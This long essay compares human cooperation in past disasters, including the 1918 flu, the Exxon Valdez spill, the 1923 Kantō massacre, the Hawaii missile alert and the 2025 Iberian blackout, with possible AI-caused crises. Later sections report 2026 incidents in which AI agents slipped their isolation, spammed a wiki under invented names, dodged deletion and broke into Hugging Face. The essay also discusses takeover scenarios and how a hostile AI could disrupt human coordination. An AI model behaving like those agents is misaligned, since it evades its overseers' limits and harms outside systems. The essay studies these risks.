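The best-known account of solidarity failing is the historian John Barry's Smithsonian Magazine article *How the Horrific 1918 Flu Spread Across America*. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 50 million and 100 million people, including about 670,000 Americans. It reached Philadelphia in early September on a Navy ship from Boston, and Wilmer Krusen, the city's public health director, promised to contain it. Doctors urged him to cancel a huge war-bond parade on 28 September. They also persuaded reporters to write about the danger, but editors refused to run the stories. The parade went ahead, and within three days all 31 of the city's hospitals were full. On the worst day, 759 people in the city died.

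Emergency Aid, the city's largest private relief society, appealed for volunteers, but by Barry's account they did not come. When the Bureau of Child Hygiene asked families to temporarily take in children whose parents were dead or dying, few replied. Emergency Aid's director complained of the city's women that "nothing seems to rouse them now". Barry found similar reports elsewhere. In Luce County, Michigan, a woman, her husband and three children were all ill. A Red Cross worker telephoned the woman's sister, who came and tapped on the window but would not talk until she had backed away to a safe distance.

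A Red Cross chairman in Kentucky reported that people were starving because the healthy were "panic stricken". The healthy mostly stayed at home rather than fleeing in panic, and avoiding a deadly infection is not irrational. But they deserted neighbours and even relatives, which field researchers seldom find after earthquakes.

Barry blames the authorities more than the virus. Officials who wanted to protect wartime morale called the disease ordinary influenza, while people could see victims turn blue and die within a day. He thinks people stopped believing anything they heard and therefore feared everything. In his lecture *The Past Is Never Dead. It's Not Even Past*, Barry (2019) offers San Francisco as an "almost perfect control". There the mayor and the city's business and labour leaders signed a full-page advertisement telling people to wear a mask and save their lives. When the schools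 closed, teachers volunteered as ambulance drivers and telephone operators. Residents organised block by block, and nobody starved.

The comparison is weaker than Barry suggests. The epidemic peaked later in San Francisco than in Philadelphia, so its leaders had more warning, and many residents had lived through the 1906 earthquake. Barry also thinks the masks did the public no good, and San Francisco had the fourth-highest number of excess deaths in the country. Its leaders' openness may have helped people keep working together, but it did not prevent a high death toll.

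Other accounts of Philadelphia contradict his. According to Penn Nursing's *Keep Calm, Don't Panic*, nuns and men and women of all social classes answered Emergency Aid's call. Society women cleaned, ran soup kitchens and lent their cars to get nurses to patients. More than fifty volunteers helped the city's visiting nurses, who made over 10,000 influenza visits, according to Penn Nursing's *The Visiting Nurse Society of Philadelphia*. When one nursing director offered to let her first-year students go home, all of them chose to stay, and six died, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Philadelphia Nurses and the Spanish Influenza Pandemic of 1918*. PhillyVoice (2018) retells a newspaper story about the Maules, the only white family in a poor neighbourhood. The husband had just died, and two or three Black women took turns nursing his widow while other neighbours fed her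 children.

National accounts are divided in the same way. Auf der Heide, drawing on historians of the pandemic, writes that volunteers came "in droves" and that taxi drivers never refused to take the sick to hospital. *Social and institutional reactions to the influenza pandemic of 1918-20* (van Bergen and Cohn, 2020) describes women's volunteering, especially in the United States, Canada and Australia, as the most remarkable response.

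Part of the disagreement is about what counts as enough help. More than 850 of Philadelphia's medical staff were overseas with the war effort, and the Red Cross generally refused Black nurses. One dispatcher received 3,100 urgent requests for nurses and could fill 193. A relief director who sees fifteen in sixteen requests go unfilled may well feel that nobody is helping, even while hundreds of volunteers are at work. Barry also cites shipyards where as few as 41 per cent of the workers turned up. He attributes this to fear, but many of the absent workers were presumably ill or nursing someone who was.

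The people in the more cheerful accounts are also mostly nurses, students, nuns and members of societies, who had a duty to be there or colleagues beside them. Barry's witnesses often describe less organised behaviour. A man from New Haven remembered that people normally took food to a sick neighbour, but in 1918 nobody came. So the epidemic may have damaged everyday neighbourliness more than organised volunteering.

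### Help left on the doorstep

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, people found ways to help others without entering their homes. *More Than a COVID-19 Response* (Fernandes-Jesus, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports that people in the United Kingdom set up more than 4,000 mutual aid groups. Volunteers shopped for people who were isolating, collected their prescriptions, walked their dogs and talked to them by phone. The government was paying the wages of millions of employees who could not work, which gave many of them time to help. The Canadian study *#Caremongering* counted 130 similar Facebook groups with 194,879 members by early May, and 96 per cent of the groups had formed within days of the pandemic's announcement.

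People had not necessarily grown kinder since 1918, because leaving groceries on a step is far less risky than changing a dying stranger's sheets. The 1918 virus was also most dangerous to the people best able to volunteer. Two thirds of those it killed were between about 18 and 45, while COVID-19 mostly killed old people.

Drury et al. (2022) found that activity in British COVID-19 Facebook groups fell by as much as 75 per cent between March and June 2020. Volunteers dropped out as the lockdown eased and fewer people needed their shopping done. But help can also fade while people still need it. Fifteen months after one flood, people who had left a support group said that having been flooded was now less important to their identity, while many others were still struggling to rebuild their homes.

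Some Covid mutual aid groups lasted for years. Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues interviewed 32 organisers from 29 groups in late 2020 and early 2021, who credited regular meetings, local alliances and volunteers' enjoyment of the work for keeping their groups going. Organisers have reason to credit their own methods, though, and the team did not compare lasting groups with groups that had folded. In *‘All together now’*, Cocking, Vestergren and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 volunteers, who often described a new shared identity and liked that the groups were local. Five years on, Big Issue's *Covid got us all in mutual aid groups* found groups that had moved into flood defence, or that resold Amazon packages to fund food banks.

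In the same weeks of March 2020, shop shelves also emptied and people complained about "panic buying". *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), by the economists Martin O'Connell, Áureo de Paula and Kate Smith, examines what British households bought. Demand for food staples and household supplies jumped in the days before lockdown, most of all among wealthier households. The jump came mainly from more households than usual buying these goods, with only small increases in how much each took per trip. It is prudent for a household that expects to be shut in to buy an extra bag of pasta, but shops can run out when millions of households do so. People who arrive late or cannot afford to buy ahead then go without, so the result can be unfair even if nobody has panicked.

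Three of the AI stories (*AI 2027*, the Sable story and Clymer's) include an engineered plague, so epidemics are a better guide to them than earthquakes. In the Sable story, people work intensely to find a cure. The record of the 1918 flu pandemic suggests that laboratories and hospitals could work this hard even while people stopped visiting their own sisters.

### When someone is to blame

Auf der Heide, who otherwise stresses how disasters unite people, allows one possible exception: long-running technological disasters involving hazardous substances. The best-known example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 24 March 1989, when the tanker hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and lost about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Within months, the sociologists Steven Picou and Duane Gill and their colleagues began surveying Cordova, a town that lived by fishing in the sound, and they went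 back for years. People in Cordova reported more stress and more disruption to their work, families and plans than people in Petersburg, an Alaskan fishing town that the oil had not reached, and the difference persisted.

Exxon's money caused some of the trouble. The company hired local people and their boats for the clean-up, and some earned so much that others called them "spillionaires". Some fishermen refused to work for the company they blamed. Lawsuits followed, and in 1994 a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages. Exxon fought the award, and some of the claimants had died by the time the US Supreme Court cut it to about $500 million in 2008.

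*Disaster, Litigation, and the Corrosive Community* (Picou, Marshall and Gill, 2004) found that people who were parties to the lawsuit, or who found it stressful, reported more distress about the spill and thought the town had suffered more damage. The study cannot fully separate the effects of the lawsuit from those of the original loss, because the people who sued had often lost the most. But the town did remain in dispute for nineteen years, whereas tornado survivors do not have to prove in court that the tornado harmed them.

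The sociologist William Freudenburg's term "corrosive community" means a community divided by blame, distrust and lawsuits after contamination or another human-made disaster. He thought such disasters divide people because they reveal that an institution has failed at a job the public trusted it to do, a failure he called "recreancy". People don't place that kind of trust in a storm, but when a company or regulator fails, they have to decide whom they can still believe, and neighbours reach different conclusions.

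Kai Erikson, another sociologist, emphasised that contamination has no clear end. Flood survivors can see the water go down, but people who may have breathed or drunk a poison wait years to learn whether it harmed them. Because of this uncertainty, some families move out while others insist that nothing is wrong and that talk of contamination is ruining house prices.

Erikson had come to the subject through Buffalo Creek, a West Virginia valley where a coal company's waste dam collapsed in 1972 and killed 125 people. He was working for the survivors' lawyers, which is a reason for some caution about his account of how badly their community suffered. He also described how the government housed survivors in trailer camps without regard to who had been neighbors. Some of the damage to the community therefore came from the relief effort and would have happened after a natural flood too.

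Disasters caused by people do not always divide the victims. Passengers helped one another after the London bombings. But the bombers attacked everyone on the train, none of the passengers depended on them for a living, and nobody doubted that there had been an explosion. An accident caused by an AI company's product could be much more like Cordova, because some residents might work for the company or rely on its services, and experts on both sides might argue for years about whether the AI was at fault.

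### When nobody can say that it has begun

Some contamination builds up for years before anyone treats it as a crisis. In the 1940s and early 1950s the Hooker company buried about 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It sold the site to the school board for one dollar, and a school and houses were built there. For about two decades residents noticed bad smells and, later, sludge in their basements, and mostly dealt with it house by house. In 1978, after reading about the problem in a newspaper, a mother named Lois Gibbs began taking a petition door to door. On 2 August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and that month residents formed a homeowners' association with Gibbs as president. The association campaigned for two years until the federal government agreed to pay for the remaining families to move.

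A slow crisis can produce an emergent group, but at Love Canal this took decades and a public declaration. The declaration on 2 August gave people who had worried separately a common problem and a date when it started, although the chemicals in the ground had not changed.

Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call this kind of threat a "creeping crisis". It develops over time and across places, and smaller events foreshadow it. Attention to it comes and goes, and the authorities never deal with it adequately. The paper is mainly about why governments respond so poorly. The idea that creeping crises seldom produce emergent groups is largely an inference from other disasters, where groups form once people decide that they must step in themselves. In a creeping crisis, people rarely decide this at the same time. The inference is reasonable, but researchers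 who travel to disasters after they strike are also badly placed to notice groups that form when no disaster has struck.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes a creeping crisis caused by AI that does not require any AI to plot against people. The paper argues that companies, governments and cultural institutions serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people less, and people lose the power to press their demands by withholding labour or money. One loss can also speed up another. For example, a state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who want those companies restrained. No single event alerts people to the danger. A man who loses his job to an AI seems to have a private misfortune, and his neighbour,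 who now pays less for the same service, may not feel threatened. Love Canal's residents, by contrast, had a health commissioner and a list of affected streets. People do organise against slow changes, as trade unions did during industrialisation, but this took generations, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, strikes would be much less effective.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) describes a catastrophe in which several kinds of harm make one another worse, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth. He distinguishes misuse and accidents from "systemic" harms, which many people's actions bring about without any single acute event. Bales expects disinformation to make people distrust reliable sources. This could hinder solidarity, because neighbours who trust different sources will struggle to agree that they face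 the same danger. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He also assumes that change will be slow enough for people to respond, which gives groups like Gibbs's more time to act than the sudden attacks in the takeover stories do.

### When the danger is a rumour

On 1 September 1923 the Great Kantō Earthquake struck Tokyo and Yokohama and killed about 105,000 people, many of them in the fires that followed. Rumours soon spread that Koreans were setting fires, planting bombs and preparing to riot. Japan had ruled Korea as a colony since 1910, and many Koreans lived in the two cities as labourers. Over several days mobs armed with swords, iron bars and bamboo sticks hunted Koreans down. Historians say that soldiers with machine guns took an active part (Balmer and Guidi, 2023, *'It hurts my heart'*).

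The vigilantes made strangers say phrases that Koreans tended to pronounce differently. In the village of Fukuda, they also killed nine Japanese pedlars from the island of Shikoku whose dialect sounded foreign to them.

Officials had helped to spread the rumour. According to Zoom Japan's *The dark side of the earthquake*, the Ministry of Home Affairs told police stations throughout the country that Koreans were plotting violent crimes and riots under cover of the chaos. Government agencies and newspapers passed the message on, so people who might have doubted a neighbour's story now heard it from the state. *The 8 p.m. Battle Cry* (2022) examines a battle-cry exercise in the plaza of the Imperial Palace on the night of 2 September, and treats the commotion in central Tokyo as partly staged.

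Nobody knows exactly how many Koreans died. Ishiguro gives a figure of more than 6,000, which also appears on a memorial in Tokyo. The Japanese government's range is 1,000 to several thousand, according to Unseen Japan's *Kanto Massacre*. Newspapers could not report the killings until late October, when the press report *Massacre of Koreans* put the dead at more than 500, not counting Tokyo.

Many of the killers were local men who had banded together to protect their streets, so they resembled the emergent groups that dig people out of rubble. But Hasegawa Kenji, a historian at Yokohama National University, told Zoom Japan that the police in Kanagawa Prefecture, which includes Yokohama, had started setting up vigilante groups about a year before the earthquake. These groups already worked with the police and took part in arrests. In the Disaster Research Center's terms, they were closer to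 an expanding organisation than to an emergent group. Calling the killings "mob violence" therefore understates the state's responsibility.

The usual explanations of why people help each other also apply to the vigilantes. They believed they faced a common danger, they could recognise one another, and they expected their neighbours to join in. The danger was imaginary, but people can cooperate against a danger that does not exist. In Turner and Killian's theory, a crowd can settle on a terrible rule. In Drury's theory, people help those they see as "us", and the vigilantes did not see Koreans that way.

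In Yokohama the police protected many Koreans by moving them onto ships in the harbour, according to the October 1923 press report. Elsewhere officers handed some over to the vigilantes, or failed to stop mobs from breaking into police stations and dragging Koreans out. *Lessons from the Great Kantō Earthquake* discusses two studies by Japan's armed forces and the Tokyo police from the early 1960s, which still raised the possibility of vigilante violence after another earthquake.

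Most disasters lead to rumours but not to massacres. Barry notes that in the United States in 1918, the *Providence Journal* told its readers every day to treat Germans and Austrians as spies unless they had known them for years. Yet the influenza does not seem to have set off collective violence against any minority. In Tokyo, a colonial government that feared revolt vouched for the rumour, and some of the vigilantes were already organised. These differences may well explain the massacre, though we cannot tell from a single case which mattered most. None of the five AI stories has people turn on an innocent minority.

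### When there are no unaffected neighbours

Barry writes that in some small native villages in Alaska and Gambia everyone died of influenza in 1918, probably because they all fell ill together and nobody was well enough to bring water. In one Alaskan village, 72 of the 80 inhabitants died within five days. In the developed world, about 2 per cent of infected people died. Lack of care does not explain the whole gap, because people who had never met any influenza virus were also more vulnerable to this one.

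Help can run out even when people are as willing to give it as before. If a share *s* of a community needs care at once, there are (1 − *s*)/*s* healthy people for each person who needs it. When 10 per cent need care, each has nine potential helpers. At 50 per cent each has one, and at 90 per cent nine patients depend on one healthy person. If only a third of the healthy are free and willing to help, a community with half its members ill has one helper for every three patients. A visitor who found people dying alone there might conclude that their neighbours had become selfish, even though the same share of healthy people had volunteered as would have in a milder outbreak.

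In a local disaster, people from outside can provide the help that the affected area lacks. Volunteers came to Kobe from the rest of Japan, and on 11 September boats took people from Manhattan to New Jersey, which had not been attacked. Philadelphia could expect little such help during the influenza pandemic in October 1918, because other cities were also short of nurses and the Army was asking for more.

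Evidence from local disasters is still useful for the first hours of a catastrophe. In southern Italy in 1980, villagers started digging out their neighbours before they could have known how far the damage extended, and there is no obvious reason they would have stopped if it had covered all of Europe. This evidence is less useful for the second or third week, when survivors need food, fuel and medicine from elsewhere. Barry thinks this dependence on outside supplies has made modern societies more vulnerable than those of 1918. He points out that American hospitals import nearly all their drugs, needles and gowns, and that companies keep small stocks and rely on steady deliveries.

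Famines offer some evidence about longer shortages. *Social Responses during Severe Food Shortages and Famine* (1980), by the anthropologist Robert Dirks, reviews accounts of famines and describes a common sequence. At first people become more active and share more than usual. As the hunger continues, they save their energy and share only with relatives and close friends. If it goes on long enough, even parents and children may stop feeding one another. Famines usually develop slowly and strike the poor first, so people might respond differently to a sudden collapse of supplies. But the generosity that disaster researchers find in the first days resembles the first stage of Dirks's sequence, and in most of the disasters they studied, food arrived from outside before a second stage could begin.

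## How have people behaved when the threat came from software or AI?

Nobody has yet lived through a catastrophe caused by AI, so the closest evidence comes from smaller events that resemble one in some way. Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025), in *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters*, sort disasters into natural, human-caused, technological, AI-caused and mixed. They could list only incidents as AI-caused, such as a self-driving Uber car killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and they wrote that no AI-caused disaster had been widely publicised.

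People react to what they think is happening, so sorting events by cause is less useful for studying how they behave. A power cut looks the same to a household whether a failed transformer or a hacker caused it. An event is better evidence about an AI crisis if people could not easily see the danger, and better still if something was working against them.

### The missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent it during an exercise. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the alert system, concluded that the employee had mistaken the exercise for a real threat.

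Officials posted on social media 13 minutes after the Hawaii missile alert that it was false, but they took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. A real missile would have landed within 12 to 15 minutes. *The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) attributes the delay to officials' belief that they needed federal approval to cancel the alert. An official report quoted by Maui Now attributes most of the delay to the agency's lack of preparation for a false alert. The plans for the exercise did not include a way to send an all-clear.

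Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress on behalf of the FCC that Hawaii's false missile alert had caused "widespread panic". People were frightened. Drivers left their cars on a highway and took shelter in a tunnel, and more than 5,000 calls overwhelmed Oahu's 911 system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile alert blunder leaves Hawaiians fearful, skeptical* (2018). But sheltering in a tunnel is sensible if a missile is coming, and Honolulu's mayor reported no major emergencies during the alert.

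In *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (2019), DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues surveyed people who had received the alert. Most did not take shelter at once, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. They checked news sites and social media and watched what others were doing, behaviour that researchers call "milling" and also see before hurricanes. Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress for Hawaii, tweeted that the alert was a mistake, and 16 per cent of respondents saw her tweet and passed it on. The team recruited respondents through social media and email, so the sample probably overrepresents people who check things online.

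Gissing and Avci used a different and equally imperfect sample, 207 people whom journalists had interviewed. They counted 136 who took some protective action. This seems to contradict the survey, but the count includes phoning or texting other people, and the three categories that involve seeking shelter total only 70. They estimated that 64 people may not have tried to check the warning at all. Of those who described their feelings, 51 said they were fearful, 21 panicked and 13 calm. Sixteen people did nothing, seven of them because they thought nothing could be done. Journalists tend to quote the more dramatic stories, so these figures, if anything, overstate how upset people were.

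The clearest problem was that people did not know what to do. In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues sorted 14,530 tweets from that morning by theme. Before the correction, people mostly tried to make sense of the alert, asked whether it was real, passed it on and said they were afraid. Afterwards they also complained that they had not known how to shelter from a missile, and asked how they could trust the next warning.

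Many people also stayed anxious for days after the false alarm, according to UC Irvine researchers who analysed more than a million tweets by people who probably lived in Hawaii. DeYoung's respondents said they would trust a future tsunami warning more than a future missile warning. She adds that false alarms generally don't make people disregard later alarms, which seems to conflict with the case of the nursing home residents who ignored a fire alarm. The difference may be that the residents had heard several false alarms, while Hawaii had one, which officials publicly explained.

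The alert is fairly good evidence about an AI crisis, which might also reach most people as a message about something they cannot see. The evidence is limited because the message came from a source people normally trust, and 36 of Gissing and Avci's interviewees found it believable because of the tension with North Korea. Also, nobody was trying to keep people confused, and everyone had the same accurate information as soon as officials corrected the mistake.

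### The day the computers crashed

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. Communications of the ACM reports that hospitals cancelled operations, airlines grounded planes and some emergency call centres failed for several hours.

The people who responded were mostly technicians. IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike's outage impact IT teams?* (2025) describes a team at the University of Illinois's engineering college that had to decide where to send help first when about 2,500 machines showed the blue error screen. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) passed on technical advice the day of the outage and a recovery tool from Microsoft two days later. Its cybersecurity adviser praised a "non-stop" effort by hospital staff. An association can be expected to praise its members, but nothing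 in either account suggests that staff were unable to cope.

In the Disaster Research Center's terms, these were established organisations working unusually hard. Emergent groups had little to do, because repairing an airline's computers takes passwords, training and permission that stranded passengers don't have. After an earthquake, almost anyone can help lift rubble. Many AI failures would limit volunteers in the same way the outage did. The outage is weaker evidence of whether people would have helped one another if they had needed food or shelter, since few of them did.

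The hospitals and the university also depended on CrowdStrike, the company that had caused the problem, to explain what had gone wrong. It published a preliminary report within a week. People harmed by an AI system would probably need its maker's help in the same way. They would be worse off if the maker did not understand the fault, or had a reason to keep quiet about it.

### A day without electricity

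On 28 April 2025 the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal, in some places for most of a day. Nobody could tell people the cause that day. Investigators published their report the following March. According to Euronews (2026), the protection system of a transformer near Granada disconnected it because the voltage was too high, which set off the wider collapse.

The state polling institute, CIS, surveyed people in mainland Spain within days of the blackout. Its *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout* (2025) reports that 88.2 per cent rated the behaviour of neighbours and others they met as good or very good, and only 3.8 per cent as bad or very bad. About 78 per cent said they had not been afraid. Fear was more common among women (29.1 per cent) than men (13.5 per cent), and most common among people aged 25 to 34.

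Respondents gave these answers after the blackout had ended safely, and men may be less willing to admit to fear. But CIS also asked what people had seen others do, which makes the answers harder to dismiss as bravado. The answers also fit news reports such as *'I filled my bathtub with water'* (Bander, 2025), which described some people in Catalonia hurrying to buy batteries and candles while others enjoyed a day in the sun.

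In the CIS survey, 26.6 per cent of respondents attributed the blackout to a deliberate act, such as a cyberattack. CIS did not report how this group rated other people's behaviour, but only 11.8 per cent of the whole sample did not rate it as good. So at least 14.8 per cent of the sample both suspected an attack and thought people had behaved well, which is more than half of those who suspected one. Some may have formed the suspicion only after the power came back, so the survey can't show how people behave while they believe someone is attacking them. It does show that many people can suspect an attack without concluding that their neighbours have become dangerous.

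People lacked information. In the Spanish survey, 59.6 per cent thought the government had not told them enough, and 28.4 per cent thought it had. Dissatisfied respondents most often wanted to know the cause, then when the power would return. The Portugal News (2025) reports a survey of about 3,000 people in Portugal in which 84.1 per cent named the loss of communications as their main difficulty. A complaints website ran that survey, and its users are not typical of the population, but the Spanish survey supports the finding, since 55.5 per cent of its respondents said they missed working phones.

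In the Spanish survey, 62.1 per cent of respondents listened to the radio, and 89.2 per cent of those listeners thought well of the information they got. Nearly half of respondents already had a battery-powered set, and another 3.3 per cent bought or borrowed one that day. A few broadcasters therefore provided most of the shared account of what was happening. This worked because the stations still had power and people believed them.

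Carlos Hernández-Echevarría of the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es told Strategic Energy Europe that TikTok had carried manipulated videos of supposed panic and crime while the country was calm. He was arguing for stricter enforcement of European rules on platforms, and he gave no figure for how many people saw the videos. The videos were a new way of spreading the old myth that disasters lead to panic and crime, and they would have been most convincing to people too far away to see the conditions for themselves.

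### A photograph of a broken bridge

One night in early December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook parts of north-west England. It did no reported damage, but a photograph spread on social media that appeared to show a railway bridge in Lancaster badly broken. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports 32 delayed services, including freight trains.

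Nobody has established who made the picture or how. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a comment published two weeks later by the law firm CMS, says that people suspected AI and that no formal investigation had begun. So the case may involve AI, but not an AI that acted by itself.

Network Rail was right to inspect the bridge. If the picture had been real, a train might have gone into the river, whereas the needless inspection caused some delays and took staff time. Staff had no quick way to tell whether the photograph was fake, so they had to go and look. That worked because there was only one bridge and they could reach it. If someone had posted fake pictures of fifty bridges at once, the company would have had to choose between stopping trains over a large area and letting some cross bridges that nobody had checked. The real earthquake also made the hoax more believable, just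 as the news about North Korea had made the missile alert more believable.

### Following a robot that had been wrong

In the Lancaster case people checked. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016) reports the best-known experiment on people who do not check. Paul Robinette and colleagues, mostly at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked volunteers to follow a robot to a meeting room. For half of them the robot performed badly, for example by leading them into the wrong room first. Then artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. The robot pointed to an exit the volunteers had not used before, although the door they had come in by was also available and marked with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes.

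In smaller follow-up tests, the team made the robot look even less reliable. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

These results surprised the researchers, who had expected the robot's earlier mistakes to matter. In computer simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot that made errors. The smoke and the alarm may explain the difference, or the volunteers, most of them students, may have assumed, correctly, that a university would not let its own robot lead them into danger.

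People in Hawaii and Spain relied on other people, but each volunteer in the experiment faced the alarm with only the robot for guidance and nobody else to ask or watch. Robinette's volunteers trusted a machine with a poor record, unlike the officials who rely on Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, but they had seconds to decide, while the officials had months. The 2016 robot could only point, whereas people can question today's chatbots. Doing so may reveal a mistake, or it may produce a fluent explanation for the wrong exit.

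### The agent incidents of 2026

Two incidents in 2026 come closer to the AI stories than anything before them, because AI systems broke the limits their makers had set. Both involved agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI was running large numbers of them under restrictions that gave them no approved way to communicate with one another. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) brings together the published accounts of both incidents.

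In May, agents began writing to DseWiki, a German-language programming site that people had edited only about twenty times in the previous ten years. They made some 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 invented names. The first person known to respond was the site's moderator, who began deleting the pages in alphabetical order. The agents then made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. A group called the Nightingale Collective later pieced together what had happened from the wiki's record, and OpenAI made a public statement on 5 September.

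In July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

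OpenAI then let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, work on its premises. It could remove confidential material from their report, and it limited them to thirty word-for-word extracts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators had far more material than people could read, so they used AI models to analyse it. They said they doubted how reliable these models were and worried that the models might resemble the agents under investigation.

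None of these people seem to have panicked or frozen. They deleted pages, announced a break-in, traced its source and wrote reports. But they were professionals and site managers dealing with damaged systems, and nobody's life was at stake. Their calm is therefore weak evidence about how the public would behave in a worse crisis.

During these incidents, nobody received a warning from inside; a few agents considered alerting a person, but none did. The people affected did not know that they had a problem in common. The moderator in May and the staff of Hugging Face in July were both dealing with OpenAI's agents, but the public learned of the two incidents separately. Some of the wiki accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. Disaster survivors usually discover that they share a danger by looking around them. In these incidents, people needed a company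 to tell them, and Simon notes that the AI industry has no agreed rules for such disclosures.

| Case | How close to an AI-caused crisis | What people did | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 2018 | Moderate: a danger people could not see, but no AI or opponent | Checked, warned relatives, sometimes sheltered | Instructions and a prompt correction |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Moderate: a software failure, but no opponent | Technicians repaired machines; most others waited | Any way for outsiders to help |
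| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Weak: an electrical fault, though a quarter suspected an attack | Stayed calm, listened to the radio, bought supplies | Working phones, news of the cause |
| Lancaster bridge, 2025 | Moderate: a probable AI image, but a small and local problem | Stopped trains and inspected the bridge | A quick test for fake pictures |
| Robot experiment, 2016 | Moderate: misplaced trust in a machine, in a staged emergency | Followed the robot | Anyone else to ask |
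| Agent incidents, 2026 | Closest: AI systems broke their limits, but endangered nobody's life | Deleted pages, disclosed, investigated | Early notice, shared information, open records |

### Agents that organise like a crowd

Simon, who now works at Microsoft Security, had previously studied how people communicate in emergencies, including the siege of the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi. When he read what the agents had written, he recognised behaviour he had seen in people who lose their usual means of communication.

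He takes the behaviour that investigators had already documented and asks which established idea from disaster research describes it. He worked only from other people's accounts, without seeing the agents' full transcripts. He tries to separate what the agents wrote, what investigators paraphrased and what he infers, and he treats a match as weaker if it appears in only one of the two incidents.

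Both incidents show convergence, with agents gathering in large numbers wherever they found they could post. Both also show improvised norms, as shared habits for naming pages and messages spread with nobody in charge. The evidence for emergent groups is stronger in the Hugging Face incident, where one agent came to direct hundreds of others although nobody had assigned them roles. Simon calls this arrangement temporary and fragile. Some agents in that incident also ran tests that were likely to end their own work, so that others could use the results. He compares this to people who make sacrifices to help strangers, but he makes no claim about the agents' motives. He found nothing like the solidarity that people in a crisis express along with their practical messages.

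Simon acknowledges that both incidents come from one company's systems, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The investigators warned that their automated analysis might exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. Some agents refused to join in, and at least one stopped another's plan, although hesitation seldom changed what an agent did. The agents may have learned these habits through ordinary training. OpenAI thinks the tendency to open unauthorised channels came from training in which several agents work together, and the models had also read many human forums.

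Another weakness is that a method that looks for matches will tend to find them. Almost any group that cooperates in a shared space could be said to converge and develop norms. The comparison would be more convincing if it predicted when agents fail to organise. Simon hypothesises that they need a pressing task in common. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where they had no outside task, one large analysis found that most conversations went nowhere, but other researchers saw much more going on. In a benchmark where agents did have to pool their information, they talked a great deal and still failed, and on the hardest tasks with fifty or more agents they failed completely.

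He also reports some evidence that a shared channel helps people. In a rescue exercise he ran with real emergency responders, a team using social media found 95.45 per cent of the simulated casualties, and a team using only conventional methods found 86.36 per cent. Those percentages would fit 21 and 19 casualties out of 22, so the difference may be only two casualties.

Perhaps the paper's most useful point is that a group can coordinate well and still be wrong. The agents organised much of their effort around the belief that a checker would read the record of their work, but it never did. Some of them began signing messages to show who had sent them, but the signatures did not show whether the messages were true. People make the same mistake. When kidnappers took three Israeli teenagers and the army banned reporting, rumours spread on WhatsApp, and people believed one of them more readily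 because it was worded like a military announcement. Officials corrected none of the rumours. During the Westgate siege, people could and did compare claims with what they saw. The vigilantes of 1923 also coordinated effectively, but around a false belief that the state had vouched for.

Simon's findings have an implication for conflict between people and AI systems, though he does not discuss it. In nearly all the disasters that field researchers have studied, only the people could improvise. A flood does not form a group or adapt to what the rescuers are doing. If agents can organise themselves too, both sides of a conflict could do so, and the agents might well be faster. In the Hugging Face incident, more than fifty agents joined the improvised channel within a few hours, while OpenAI took days to find that its agents were behind the attack. But the agents' arrangements often broke down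 as the agents got in each other's way, and neither speed nor signatures corrected their central mistake.

In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, researchers expose Agent-4 by questioning copies of it that can no longer coordinate their answers. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were also meant to be isolated from one another, but they found a way around the isolation, and no person noticed in time.

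## Would the findings hold against an AI that plans its attack?

Disaster researchers have mostly studied how people cope with dangers such as earthquakes and floods, which don't deliberately interfere with their efforts. A capable AI that set out to harm people could choose when to attack and act where nobody would notice. It could disrupt the channels people use to compare notes, send false reassurances, or win the trust of the people it was attacking, as Sable does when they ask it to cure the plague it caused. It could also read the published research and plan around whatever usually helps survivors.

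Someone could accept every finding about earthquakes and fires and still doubt that the findings would hold against an AI that plans its attack. On this view, people behave well when they can see the danger and reach one another, and the AI would prevent both.

### A disaster that gives no warning

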